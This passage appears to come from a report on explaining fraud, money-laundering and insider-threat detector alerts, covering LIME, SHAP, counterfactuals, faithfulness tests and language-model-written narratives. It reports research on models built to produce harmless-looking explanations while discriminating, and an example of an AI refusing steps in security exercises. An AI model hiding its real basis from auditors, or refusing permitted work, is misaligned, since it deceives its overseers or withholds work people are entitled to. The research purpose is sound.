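The sum runs over the altered copies z. The model's score for a copy is f(z), the simple formula's score is g(z), and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original case. The weights in the finished formula g are the explanation. The formula matches the model well only for cases close to the original, so a LIME explanation of one account may be useless for the next.

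SHAP guarantees that its contributions add up to the model's score. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's contributions may not add up under its usual settings, but that a particular choice of weights makes LIME's calculation produce Shapley values. The next section discusses how far either method reports what really drove a score.

Ribeiro and colleagues show how such a chart can help a reader who knows the subject. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that for one post it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Similarly, a fraud analyst who saw that a score depended mostly on a branch code would know to distrust it. Spotting such flaws is probably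 the best use of an attribution for an investigator, because recognising an absurd reason is much easier than verifying a plausible one.

### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have agreed if they earned £45,000. In general form, the model gave score p because certain inputs had certain values, and it would have given p′ if those inputs had other values and everything else stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though Wachter and colleagues think several different counterfactuals are often more informative than the smallest one.

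Counterfactual explanations were designed to help people subject to automated decisions understand, contest or change the result. They also suit investigators, because they can point to particular records. Abolfadl prefers statements such as "removing these two payments moves the score below threshold" because an investigator can check them against the account, unlike a feature attribution. Checking the claim about the score requires running the model again, but the investigator can check that the payments exist and what they were for, and their purpose usually decides the case.

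Removing whole payments also avoids a weakness in the general form, which can describe an impossible account. For example, "if the account had had five new payers and everything else had stayed the same" may imply that five people sent as many payments as eleven did. If the software deletes the payments and recalculates every input, it at least compares the account with one that could exist.

A counterfactual tells an investigator little when the score is very close to the threshold, because almost any small change would remove the flag. In Abolfadl's tests, the threshold that minimised cost was about 0.0004. Converting a model to another file format changed its scores by less than a ten-millionth on average, yet it altered the decision on 774 of 303,129 payments and produced 12% more alerts. The explanation should therefore show how far the score is from the threshold.

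Similar past cases are more useful than attributions or counterfactuals for judging whether the model tends to be right about cases like this one. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) built a display that shows the past cases most like a new alert, drawn from those with a known outcome. Each case is a dot, with more similar cases placed closer together and colours showing how each one turned out. If most of the nearest cases were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert.

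Deciding what counts as "similar" is difficult. Suppose a model's decision tree first splits payments by whether they exceed $10,000. Payments of $9,990 and $10,010 can then take completely different paths through the model, even if they are otherwise identical. Weerts and colleagues therefore also tried comparing cases by their SHAP contributions, which groups cases that the model scored high for the same reasons.

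They tested the idea first with simulated analysts. Each analyst's confidence in an alert was the share of bad cases among its neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more. On three of four data sets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank, this confidence mostly ranked alerts better than the model's own score, and comparing SHAP contributions usually worked best. On the fraud data it took about 20 neighbours to beat the model, so showing only the most similar case would probably not be enough.

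Four fraud analysts at the Dutch bank Rabobank then tried the display while thinking aloud. On average, they rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 and its ease of use at 5.96. (The paper labels the second figure "utility", but the questionnaire it describes measures ease of use.) These ratings are good, but the sample was very small, and the test did not measure whether the analysts made better decisions.

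The colours include earlier investigators' mistakes, as a rule's track record does. In money laundering, the truth about many cases is never established, and Weerts and colleagues recommend a separate colour for unverified cases. This still seems the most promising of the classifier explanations for an investigator, because a cleared case comes with the reason for clearing it, which may apply again.

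### Unusual compared with what

An anomaly detector's flag contains no information about wrongdoing. The Rwandan mobile-money system described earlier includes an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild records but rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. According to *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, the system marks an alert when the rebuilding error is above the 99.5th percentile of errors on a validation set. By definition, one record in 200 in that set would exceed the limit even if every customer were honest.

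The explanation has to name the comparison, because changing it can change everything else. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, propose contrasting each anomaly with the nearest normal example. Their software collects cases that the detector scores as clearly normal, making sure that every normal mode of operation is represented, and picks the one closest to the anomaly. It then moves in small steps from the normal example to the anomaly and adds up how much each input changes the score on the way. (The technique is called integrated gradients.)

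Sipple and Youssef illustrate the problem with an anomaly that lies equally far from two normal examples. Comparing it with one example attributes the anomaly entirely to the first input, while comparing it with the other attributes it entirely to the second. Both explanations are correct. They worked with building ventilation and aircraft engines, where technicians can list the normal modes. People can be normal in many more ways, so the choice of comparison is much more open to dispute when the case is a person.

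An analyst may also miss the decisive fact among dozens of inputs. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem with sequential feature explanations, which order the inputs and reveal them one at a time until the analyst can decide. An explanation is better if the analyst needs to see fewer inputs.

The researchers compared four ways to order the inputs, all based on the detector's own estimate of how common each combination of values is. Marginal methods start with the values that look most abnormal by themselves. Dropout methods start with the inputs whose removal makes the whole case look most normal. Each has a simple version, which ranks every input separately, and a sequential version, which accounts for the inputs already shown.

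The tests covered more than 10,000 data sets derived from seven collections, and one standard set of network intrusions with 41 inputs. All four methods did better than a random order, often much better. The marginal methods were generally at least as good as dropout and sometimes far better. On the intrusion data, they needed only about one input on average.

Siddiqui and colleagues used trained classifiers in place of real analysts, and counted an anomaly as detected once the estimated probability that the case was normal fell to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Their measure covers only true anomalies, and they accept that the order of the facts may not help anyone clear a normal case faster. This is a serious limitation when most flags are false. The most suspicious facts come first by design, so a person who stops early has seen only the case against the customer. A system could easily show the most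 ordinary facts about the account next to the suspicious ones.

Another option is a detector that produces its explanation as it works. Diop (2026) objects in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* that SHAP and LIME have to query an anomaly detector thousands of times for each case and still only approximate it. Diop's detector measures how far each case sticks out from the rest of the data in many directions. Each direction is a combination of inputs, so the directions in which a case sticks out serve as its explanation, without extra computation.

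Once people have confirmed a set of anomalies, software can also describe them in groups. Macha and Akoglu (2017), in *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules*, look for the shortest set of value ranges that covers the anomalies and leaves out nearly all normal cases. In a demonstration with face photographs, the method sorted nine odd images into people with sunglasses, people with white T-shirts and one man with a beard who fitted neither group. For a bank, the method would produce a readable rule, such as "account under three months old and more than eight new payers". Such a rule helps with a queue of similar cases, though it only describes what the confirmed cases have in common.

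### Which links, and which passages

A network method needs an explanation in terms of links. In *PROVEX*, Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) added an explainer to a detector that reads a computer's activity logs. The detector treats programs, files and network addresses as points and events as links between them. It learns to predict what kind of event comes next, and treats events it predicts badly as anomalous. The explainer looks for the smallest set of links that would still produce the high anomaly score.

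They tried it on one attack, recorded in 2018 in an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The top-ranked link was the web server starting a command shell, which web servers rarely do. Deleting that link cut the anomaly score by 78% and the alert disappeared. Deleting the shell's use of a particular library file cut the score by 52%, and deleting its connection to an outside address cut it by 41%. Deleting two links that the explainer had ranked low changed the score by 3% and 1%.

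The three large reductions add up to 171% because the links form a chain, and breaking it at any point lowers the score. The reductions therefore can't be read as shares of the blame, but an analyst still learns where to look and in what order things happened.

Dhanuka and Rastogi warn that the explainer works just as well on false alarms. After the attack, the detector flagged some rare but harmless events, including unusual maintenance activity, and the explanation listed the links that had looked odd. A clear explanation of which links looked odd is therefore not evidence that the alert is right. Dhanuka and Rastogi also have not formally tested the explanations with professional analysts.

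In payment networks, who a customer is linked to matters more than the link itself. OCBC's inputs include the number of connected customers who have been the subject of a suspicious transaction report, and the value of payments linked to them. Such a report records only a suspicion, so a customer can get a higher score for paying somebody another analyst once found suspicious. The explanation "linked to high-risk party" hides this, while "paid $200 to a person named in one report in 2024, outcome unknown" shows the investigator how weak the evidence is.

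Sometimes there is hardly any network to explain. In Abolfadl's simulation, high scores were concentrated among payments to new recipients with almost no history. At least half of the explained cases had at most one link to choose from, so the useful fact in those cases is that the recipient is new.

When a language model flags a case by reading text, the explanation consists of passages from that text and the instruction the model was given. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to searching the long records that AI systems produce. Its running example is a set of security exercises on which an AI did worse than expected, partly because it refused to carry out some steps. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that used different words. Dubois and colleagues then gave a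 language model definitions of four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal, and had it classify whole transcripts.

Any such flag depends on how the definitions are worded, so an investigator needs to read them. Dubois and colleagues recommend putting a category's full definition, including examples, into one self-contained document. They also advise making the model cite the relevant lines of the text it classifies, because models sometimes report content that is clearly not in the text. Software can check whether a quoted passage exists, but a person still has to read what surrounds it, since a user quoting a threat they have received produces the same words as a user making one.

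The explanation should also include the model's version, because different models can apply the same definitions differently. Dubois and colleagues recommend validating the whole set-up again after a change of model. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes a money-laundering system that draws on the bank's own policies and its notes on interpreting warning signs, so even two flags raised on the same day may be based on different instructions.

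OCBC's language model, by contrast, only rewords a classifier's chart. Its prompt contains the customer's score, how that score ranks, and the ten largest contributions with their values. The prompt doesn't include the payments, so the model's text adds no evidence.

### One account, three flags

A student has had a bank account for 14 months, with a small monthly wage from a part-time job. Between 4 and 8 May, eleven people who have never paid her before send her $800 each, $8,800 in total. Five hours after the last payment arrives, she sends $8,600 to a foreign company. A rule, a classifier and an anomaly detector all flag the account. (The account and all the figures are invented.)

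The explanation for the rule could be this:

> The account received money from eleven new payers in seven days (the limit is eight), and 98% of the money left within 48 hours (the limit is 80%). The twelve payments are listed below. Of the last 150 flags from this rule, 22 led to a report.

The rule describes anyone who collects money for a group and passes it on, so meeting it does not necessarily indicate mule activity. A count further above the limit, such as eleven payers against a limit of eight, means that the group was larger, not that an offence was more serious.

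The classifier's score is 0.60, and the threshold is 0.50. Its explanation splits the log-odds into contributions, as TreeSHAP does at OCBC. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the score. Contributions add up on this scale, but they would not as percentages.

| Item | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline (average score of about 1%) | −4.6 |
| Eleven new payers in seven days | +2.1 |
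| 98% of incoming money left within 48 hours | +1.9 |
| Activity this week compared with the last six months | +1.1 |
| Account open for 14 months | +0.5 |
| Regular wage | −0.4 |
| All other inputs together | −0.2 |
| Total (score of 0.60) | +0.4 |

Under the table, the display should add a counterfactual and the past cases:

> Without the $8,600 payment on 8 May, the score would be 0.17 and the account would not be flagged. Of the 25 past accounts with the most similar contributions, 14 were mules and 11 were cleared, seven of those because the owner was collecting money for a group.

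People are likely to misread these contributions as causes. The +2.1 means that the number of new payers raised the score by 2.1 in this model, relative to this baseline. It does not mean that new payers lead to fraud, or that they make up 42% of the case against her (2.1 of the total rise of 5.0). The +0.5 for the age of the account is even easier to misuse. An investigator might write "recently opened account" in a report as if it were a suspicious act, when every customer's account is new at some point.

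The score of 0.60 means a 60% chance only if about 60% of accounts with that score turn out to be mules. OCBC tests for this and adjusts its scores where necessary. A display should show whether anyone has done this.

For the anomaly detector, the comparison comes first:

> This week is unusual for this customer and for students at this bank. She normally has zero to two new payers a month. Her score is higher than 99.6% of 4,200 student accounts; 17 accounts scored as high or higher. The detector has no data on whether any of these customers did anything wrong.

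Without the last two sentences, many readers would mistake the 99.6% rank for the probability of a crime. In that group, 17 students are bound to rank at least that high, and some of them may also have organised a holiday.

All three flags come from the same twelve payments, so together they are much weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be. The counterfactual is probably the most useful line for the investigator, because it singles out the one payment that matters and leads to the question of who received it. The foreign company is a travel agency, and the student has a booking for twelve people.

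## Whether an explanation is true to the detector

The chart for the student's account attributes most of her score to eleven new payers and to how quickly the money left. An investigator can check both facts against the account in a minute, but can't tell from the account whether they affected the score. The score may have depended mostly on something that tends to accompany them, such as the branch where she banks, even though the explanation software attributed it to the payers.

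Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the detector's output, while plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to a reader. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, and cites evidence that coherent explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its decision.

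An explanation can be faithful to the detector even when the flag is wrong. The student was collecting money for a holiday, so her flag would be a false alarm even if the chart of her score were perfectly faithful. A reason can also look absurd and still be faithful, as was probably true of the word "Posting" in LIME's chart of the religious post. An unfaithful explanation that looks reasonable does more harm, because nothing in it gives the investigator a reason to check.

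Fraud researchers seldom test whether an explanation is true to the detector. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) cites a review by Zafar and Wu in which more than 80% of studies used how well the model predicted fraud as a substitute for evaluating its explanations.

### Removing inputs to test an explanation

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input and measuring how the detector's score changes. They mask the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, which should lower the score a lot if the explanation is faithful. This measure is usually called comprehensiveness. They can also keep only those inputs and mask the rest, which should hardly change the score. This is usually called sufficiency.

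Masking can create cases that could not exist, and a model's response to them may be close to arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Hooker and colleagues in which this effect alone could make an explanation appear faithful. They also report that the method ranked highest on one faithfulness measure often ranks last on another, so a single good result from a vendor is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful.

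*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows how much the test conditions can matter. The researchers replaced inputs with average values and checked whether the inputs with large attributions changed the score most. They compared LIME's standard settings with settings adapted to network traffic in 12 combinations of classifier and data set. In five of them, the correlation between attributions and score changes switched sign. For neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

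Getting the same chart on every run also doesn't show that the explanation is true to the detector. Standard LIME picked exactly the same top inputs on repeated runs in six of the 12 combinations, and the correlation changed sign in at least two of those six.

How often an explanation fails also depends on the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness test 6% of the time on house-price data, but on wine-quality data SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. A bank therefore has to test explanations on its own detector and customer data.

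One way to test an explanation is to make the model rely on a feature that the testers chose. Sarpong and Commey describe a method from text classification in which researchers insert a meaningless marker into the training data, confirm that the model has learned to rely on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. A bank could do the same by adding a dummy code to the mule accounts in a copy of its training data. It could then check the explanation against a known right answer about the model, which a person's opinion of the chart can't provide.

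Such tests assume that nobody is trying to cheat. Slack and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey summarise, showed that someone can train a model that discriminates on real cases but produces harmless-looking explanations under LIME and SHAP. The trick exploits the unnatural inputs that both methods feed to the model. A bank therefore has good reason to run its own tests when one vendor supplies both the detector and its explanations.

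### Three levels of support

A feature is anything an explanation can name, from an input such as the number of new payers to a pattern inside a neural network. Angdembay distinguishes three levels of support for the claim that a feature explains an alert.

| Level | What a test has to show |
|---|---|
| Association | The feature is more active in cases of misuse than in others |
| Dependence | Changing the feature changes the detector's output |
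| Specific dependence | The dependence is specific to the behaviour being explained, and the result survives the comparison and assumptions declared for it |

Suppose a feature tracks long working days. It may be more active when staff copy files in the evening, which is an association. The model may also rely on it to predict what happens on any long day, which is dependence. The feature belongs in an explanation of misuse only if the model relies on it more on days of misuse than on other days. Even that would not show that the feature represents malicious intent.

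### What an insider-threat score measures

Angdembay's November 2026 audit applies these levels to detectors that look for employees misusing their access. It uses the CERT data sets, which are activity logs from a simulated organisation with scripted incidents. Software converts each worker's day into text, with a profile (the date, organisational details and a simulated personality) followed by the day's activity. The main detector is Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model that Angdembay trained further on the days of workers with no recorded misuse.

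A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability for each one based on those before it. Surprisal measures how badly it predicted the token that actually came next:

surprisal = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. The detector's anomaly score is the average surprisal over the day's text, so a high score means the model predicted that text poorly.

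The average includes the profile, which can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to what the worker did. Angdembay therefore scored the same predictions in three ways. The table gives the chance that a day with an incident scores higher than a normal day, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Tokens counted in the score | Compared with any worker's normal days | Compared with the same insider's normal days |
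|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Averaging only the behaviour tokens, with the model and its predictions unchanged, raised the within-user figure from 0.684 to 0.851 and improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The usual evaluation would have measured little of this improvement, because 99.53% of its comparisons pair the days of different people. The audit did not test whether ranking each insider's days better would produce fewer false alerts at a working threshold.

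The new score still reflects links the detector learned between particular people and particular behaviour, so labelling it "based on behaviour only" would be wrong. When Angdembay paired a day's behaviour with another worker's profile, the trained detector's predictions of that behaviour worsened by about 0.15 nats per token. The swap hardly affected the predictions of the original model, before the extra training.

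### Features inside the model

Surprisal identifies the entries that the model found hard to predict, but it doesn't explain what the model relied on when it made the prediction. For that, researchers look at the model's internal state, which in this detector is a list of 4,096 numbers at each token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary:

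state ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a constant

Each pattern d is a feature, and z is how active it is at that token. "Sparse" means nearly all the z values are zero. Angdembay's dictionary had 8,192 features, with at most four active at once. It described what the extra training had changed, which is the difference between the trained detector's state and the original model's. The explanation consisted of the five features whose activity on incident days most exceeded their activity in a group of workers with no insiders.

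In an exploratory analysis of a second data set, with only five insiders, changing the comparison group or giving each insider equal weight replaced many of the chosen features. The original five features were active on 14 of the 73 incident days not used to choose them, and those 14 days came from two insiders. Giving each insider equal weight produced features that were active on 39 days across all five insiders, but one insider still accounted for most of the difference that led to these features being chosen. On the days held back for testing, they were more active than normal for three insiders and less active than normal for two.

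An investigator who saw such a feature labelled "insider behaviour" would partly be seeing a description of one or two people. An anomaly score with an unnamed comparison population has the same problem, but here the problem is inside the explanation, where investigators are unlikely to look for it.

Angdembay tested whether the model depended on the five features by setting them to zero inside the model and measuring how much worse it predicted behaviour. On incident days, surprisal rose by 4.41 thousandths of a nat per token, which was 4.28 thousandths more than in a control that set five other frequently active features to zero. The model therefore depended on the chosen features, but only slightly.

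But it did not depend on them more on incident days. Measured against the same control, the effect was 0.00460 nats smaller on those days than on matched normal days. The explanation therefore reached the second level of support but not the third.

An explanation based on the features also failed a corrected test. When Angdembay ran the test on all 1,362 incident days, copying feature values from innocent workers into an insider's day made the model's predictions worse than copying values from other insiders did. An earlier analysis had seemed to show that innocent workers' values repaired the predictions, but that result came from picking the donor whose values worked best.

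### The tipping radius

Removing a feature also disturbs a model in other ways, so the result can depend on the choice of control. A stricter control is an edit that matches the removal as closely as possible but leaves the chosen features at their original values. If the removal does more damage than this control, the extra damage is the features' effect.

"As closely as possible" requires a metric, a rule for how much a change in each neuron counts. One standard metric counts every neuron equally, and another counts a change relative to that neuron's typical size. The two select different controls and so give different effects for the same removal. Angdembay's main contribution is a measure of how fragile a result is to this choice, called the tipping radius:

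r* = 2|θ| ÷ (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_d|)

Here θ is the measured effect, and each c is the rate at which θ changes as the metric gives one neuron more weight (on a logarithmic scale). Moving the metric a distance r in the worst direction changes θ by about r ÷ 2 times the sum of the rates. The tipping radius is the distance at which this change cancels θ. For example, if θ is 4 and the rates add up to 40, the radius is 0.2. A metric that changes the relative size of any two edits by at most a factor of e^0.2, or about 22%, could then erase the effect.

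Angdembay ran the test 34 times on seven language models. In 33 runs, the distance from the starting metric to the worst-case metric was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard metrics. Switching to the worst-case metric removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size mostly changed the effect by 11% or less, and by up to 27.5% in five runs where the effect was small or uncertain. Most of these results would therefore have passed an ordinary robustness check.

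Someone who knows the outcome could choose a metric that makes a feature look important or irrelevant, and the choice would seem reasonable to a reader. Angdembay recommends fixing the metric before seeing any results and publishing the tipping radius with the results. The radius is predicted from a linear approximation, so it can be somewhat too large or too small.

The evidence is limited because the CERT data are simulated and the runs on real activity logs tested only the choice of metric. Most of the 34 runs used openly released models not trained to detect insiders. On the trained detectors, the effect was often too small to measure, and for one detector a valid control was possible for only 3 of 600 days. Angdembay studied no analysts, employers or workers, so we don't know whether such tests would improve decisions.

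For now, internal features should probably serve as clues for the developer and stay out of the case file. The log entries with the highest surprisal are safer to show, because they account exactly for the score and an analyst can read them.

### Two explanations of the same flag

Comparing several explanation methods may not establish faithfulness, because the methods often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The conflicts that mattered to them were differences in the top inputs, in their order, or in whether an input counted for or against someone.

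The simplest measure of agreement is feature agreement, the number of inputs that appear in both top lists divided by the length of one list. Suppose one method's top three inputs for the student are, in order, new payers, speed of withdrawal and recent activity, and another's are speed of withdrawal, account age and new payers. The lists share two of three inputs, so feature agreement is 0.67. Rank agreement counts only the inputs that hold the same position in both lists, so here it is zero.

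Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets and found that they often disagreed. On criminal-risk data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on photographs.

The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these tools and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

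Explanation methods disagree largely because they calculate different things. Suppose a model gives the same high score to every account with more than eight new payers. For an account with eleven, changing the number to ten or twelve makes no difference, so a method that measures the local slope assigns the number of payers almost no importance. SHAP compares the account with an average one and assigns the number a lot of importance, and both results are faithful to the model.

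*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found signs of this difference in a test that grouped people's ages into bands. Changes in SHAP's contribution for age correlated with changes in the model's score at 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME, which measures a slope, the correlation was about 0.10. When the researchers repeated the calculation for a single case, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, so some apparent disagreement is only noise.

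To rule out such causes, Sarpong and Commey suggest that developers first check that both methods explain the same output using the same inputs, then compare the methods' baselines and treatment of unknown inputs, and finally estimate each method's sampling error with a much larger sample. If the methods still differ, the disagreement is real.

Replacing the model can change the reasons even when the flag stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 data sets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their top three inputs, and in 8.0% they shared none. Repeated runs of TreeSHAP on one model gave identical results, so sampling noise did not cause the differences. In one comparison, a person's sex could be among the top reasons under one model but not under the other.

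*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different attributions are not conclusive evidence that two models work differently inside. Whether or not they do, a bank that replaces its detector could give a customer a new reason for the same flag on the same payments.

### What to show when explanations disagree

Several researchers have tried to resolve the conflict between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that the methods agree more. That may produce simpler models, but methods can also agree on a wrong answer. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) ranks the inputs under each method and averages the ranks, giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. But an average of a local slope and a comparison with a typical customer measures neither, and the weighting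 reduces the influence of a method that is right when the others are wrong.

When explanation methods disagree, it seems better to show the disagreement. Pirie and colleagues describe an earlier display by Roy and colleagues that coloured an input green if two methods agreed on the direction of its effect and red if they didn't. *XALIGN* (2026) puts TreeSHAP, LIME and KernelSHAP (the sampling version of SHAP) side by side. It treats disagreement as a sign that an analyst should look more carefully before accepting the explanation or acting on the prediction, and agreement as a practical sign of robustness. Agreement is less convincing, though, when two of the three methods estimate Shapley values.

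Three charts are too many for an investigator with 20 minutes. The bank could choose one method before any case arises, so that nobody can pick the most damning chart afterwards, and run a second method in the background. The investigator would see a short note only when the two conflicted. For the student, it might read as follows (the conflict is invented):

> Both methods identify the new payers and the speed of withdrawal as factors in the score. They give opposite results on whether the account's age counts for or against the customer, so that part of the explanation is unreliable. Without the $8,600 payment, the score would fall from 0.60 to 0.17.

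The last sentence is more useful than a third chart because it shows what the detector does when one real record is missing. Nothing in the note makes the student look more or less guilty. Two explanations that agree about one model add no evidence about the customer, unlike two detectors that flag the same account.

### An explanation of a laundering network

Explaining network detectors poses a further difficulty because the explainer can only choose among the links it is given. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, using about five million simulated payments, 0.10% of them illicit. The simulation's records show which payments belong to the same laundering ring. The researchers took illicit payments from known rings and used GNNExplainer to identify the other payments that mattered most to the detector's prediction.

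Each answer's score was its overlap with the true ring, which is the number of payments in both divided by the number in either. For the best detector, the average overlap was 21.4%. Using the detector's own attention weights, the numbers it computes to set how much each link counts, gave 10.5%, and a random choice gave 1.0%. If the answer and the ring each contain ten payments, an overlap of 21.4% means they share between three and four.

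The average also hides large differences between laundering patterns.

| Pattern | Part of the ring within reach | GNNExplainer's overlap | Attention weights' overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in (many accounts pay one) | 100% | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| Fan-out (one account pays many) | 100% | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Gather-scatter (money collects, then spreads) | 100% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Stack (money passes through layers of accounts) | 24.4% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

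The explainer recovered none of the stack with the two weaker detectors, and with the best one the overlap was only 4.09%. Most of the ring was too many steps from the flagged payment for the detector or the explainer to reach. The 4.09% overstates the overlap with the whole ring, because Shahbazi and colleagues scored the answers only against the part within reach.

In another pattern, called bipartite, no other payment in the ring was within reach, so the researchers left that pattern out of the results. Counting it as zero would lower the average from 21.4% to 18.7%. The researchers sampled only five payments per pattern, so the figures for individual patterns are rough.

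Shahbazi and colleagues call this overlap faithfulness, but it measures whether an explanation lists the ring, not whether it reports what the detector relied on. A detector might flag a payment mainly because of its currency and the time of day. An explainer that reported this accurately would score zero, while one that happened to list the ring would score 100%. Dhanuka and Rastogi, working with computer logs, came closer to testing what the detector relied on by deleting links and checking how the detector's score changed.

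Overlap with the ring is still worth measuring, because an investigator wants to find the other accounts. If deleting the listed links removes the flag but few of them belong to the ring, the explainer may be working properly while the detector relies on poor clues. The display should also show how many steps the search covered, because an investigator could otherwise easily mistake a short list of linked accounts for the whole network.

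### When a language model writes the explanation

Using a language model to reword an attribution chart, as OCBC does, adds another step where errors can occur. Even if the prose matches the chart, it can misrepresent the detector, because the chart may be wrong.

In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the bank instructs the model to fill in a fixed template of red flags, reasons and references to the evidence, to cite only the ten inputs in its prompt, and not to speculate.

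The bank tried three language models on 20 alerts, and independent evaluators scored the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Average scores for factual accuracy were 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55. The most common errors were exaggerated contributions, some ten times too large, and incorrect interpretations of the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. The second-place model was also more likely to invent contributions or misstate how a customer ranked against others.

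OCBC chose the most accurate model, tightened the instructions and added periodic human review. According to the paper, the texts can still subtly misrepresent the evidence in plausible language. The chosen model also scored only 2.90 for completeness, which measures whether it covered the signals an analyst would expect.

All 20 alerts in the test concerned confirmed mules, so the results can't show what the models write about an innocent customer, for whom a fluent list of red flags would do the most damage. The template adds to this risk because it calls for red flags and seems to have no place for facts that lowered the score. The student's regular wage could be among the ten contributions and still be left out of the text.

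People misread attributions too. The OCBC paper reports that low account activity produces negative contributions, which lower the risk score according to the paper's own chart, but it concludes that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule. If the people who built the system can make this mistake, an analyst would probably not notice a language model making it.

### Checking a text claim by claim

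Reading a text as a whole is a poor way to catch such errors, because good prose makes them easy to miss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, cite a study in which a language model that graded explanations rewarded fluent but factually wrong ones. They instead split each explanation into separate claims and check every claim against a record.

One test of explanations uses photographs of manufactured goods in which people have already marked the defects. A small language model reads only the explanation and records whether it reports a defect, what type, and where. Because the model never sees the photograph, it can't correct the explanation's mistakes. Fixed rules then compare the recorded claims with the marked defects.

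The rules give each text two scores between 0 and 1, one for faithfulness and one for completeness. Faithfulness here means that the text's claims about the photograph are correct, which differs from being true to a detector. If the text is wrong about whether there is a defect, both scores are 0. Otherwise, one wrong detail lowers faithfulness by 0.5, and a second lowers it by another 0.25. Completeness starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.25 for each correct detail. A text that names the right type of defect in the wrong place gets 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.75 for completeness.

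The second score, completeness, is necessary because a vague text can score well on faithfulness. "There is a defect" gets full marks for faithfulness but only 0.5 for completeness. Of 11 language models, the one that scored highest on faithfulness did so largely because it used stock sentences with few details to get wrong.

The scores matched human judgement well. Their rank correlation with two experts' ratings was about 0.94 for faithfulness, and 0.89 and 0.83 for completeness. However, Wang and colleagues could check only what people had marked. One model often stated the number of defects, and their rules ignored those claims.

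A bank has no marked record of who is guilty, but it does have the account and the attribution. Suppose a language model wrote this about the student: "Eleven new payers sent $8,800, which added 21 points to the log-odds. The account was opened recently. The customer appears to be acting on instructions." The checks might come out like this (the text is invented):

| Claim | Compared with | Result |
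|---|---|---|
| Eleven new payers sent $8,800 | The payment records | Correct |
| They added 21 points to the log-odds | The attribution | Wrong: the contribution was 2.1 |
| The account was opened recently | The opening date, 14 months ago | Undecided until the bank defines "recently" |
| She is acting on instructions | Nothing | Unsupported |
| Her regular wage lowered the score | The attribution | Missing from the text |

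Software can correct the number and add the wage without human help. The unsupported claim should never reach the investigator, even with a warning beside it. It is the only sentence in the text about the student's intentions, so it is probably the one the investigator would remember.

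## What agreement between methods shows

When two detectors flag the same account, the second flag can add evidence about the customer, whereas a second explanation of the same detector's flag can't. How much the second flag adds depends mainly on how often the second detector repeats the first one's mistakes, which can't be learned from the flags themselves or from testing each detector separately.

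### What a second flag adds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one possibility over another. For a flag, it is

likelihood ratio = chance of a flag if the case is true ÷ chance of a flag if the case is innocent

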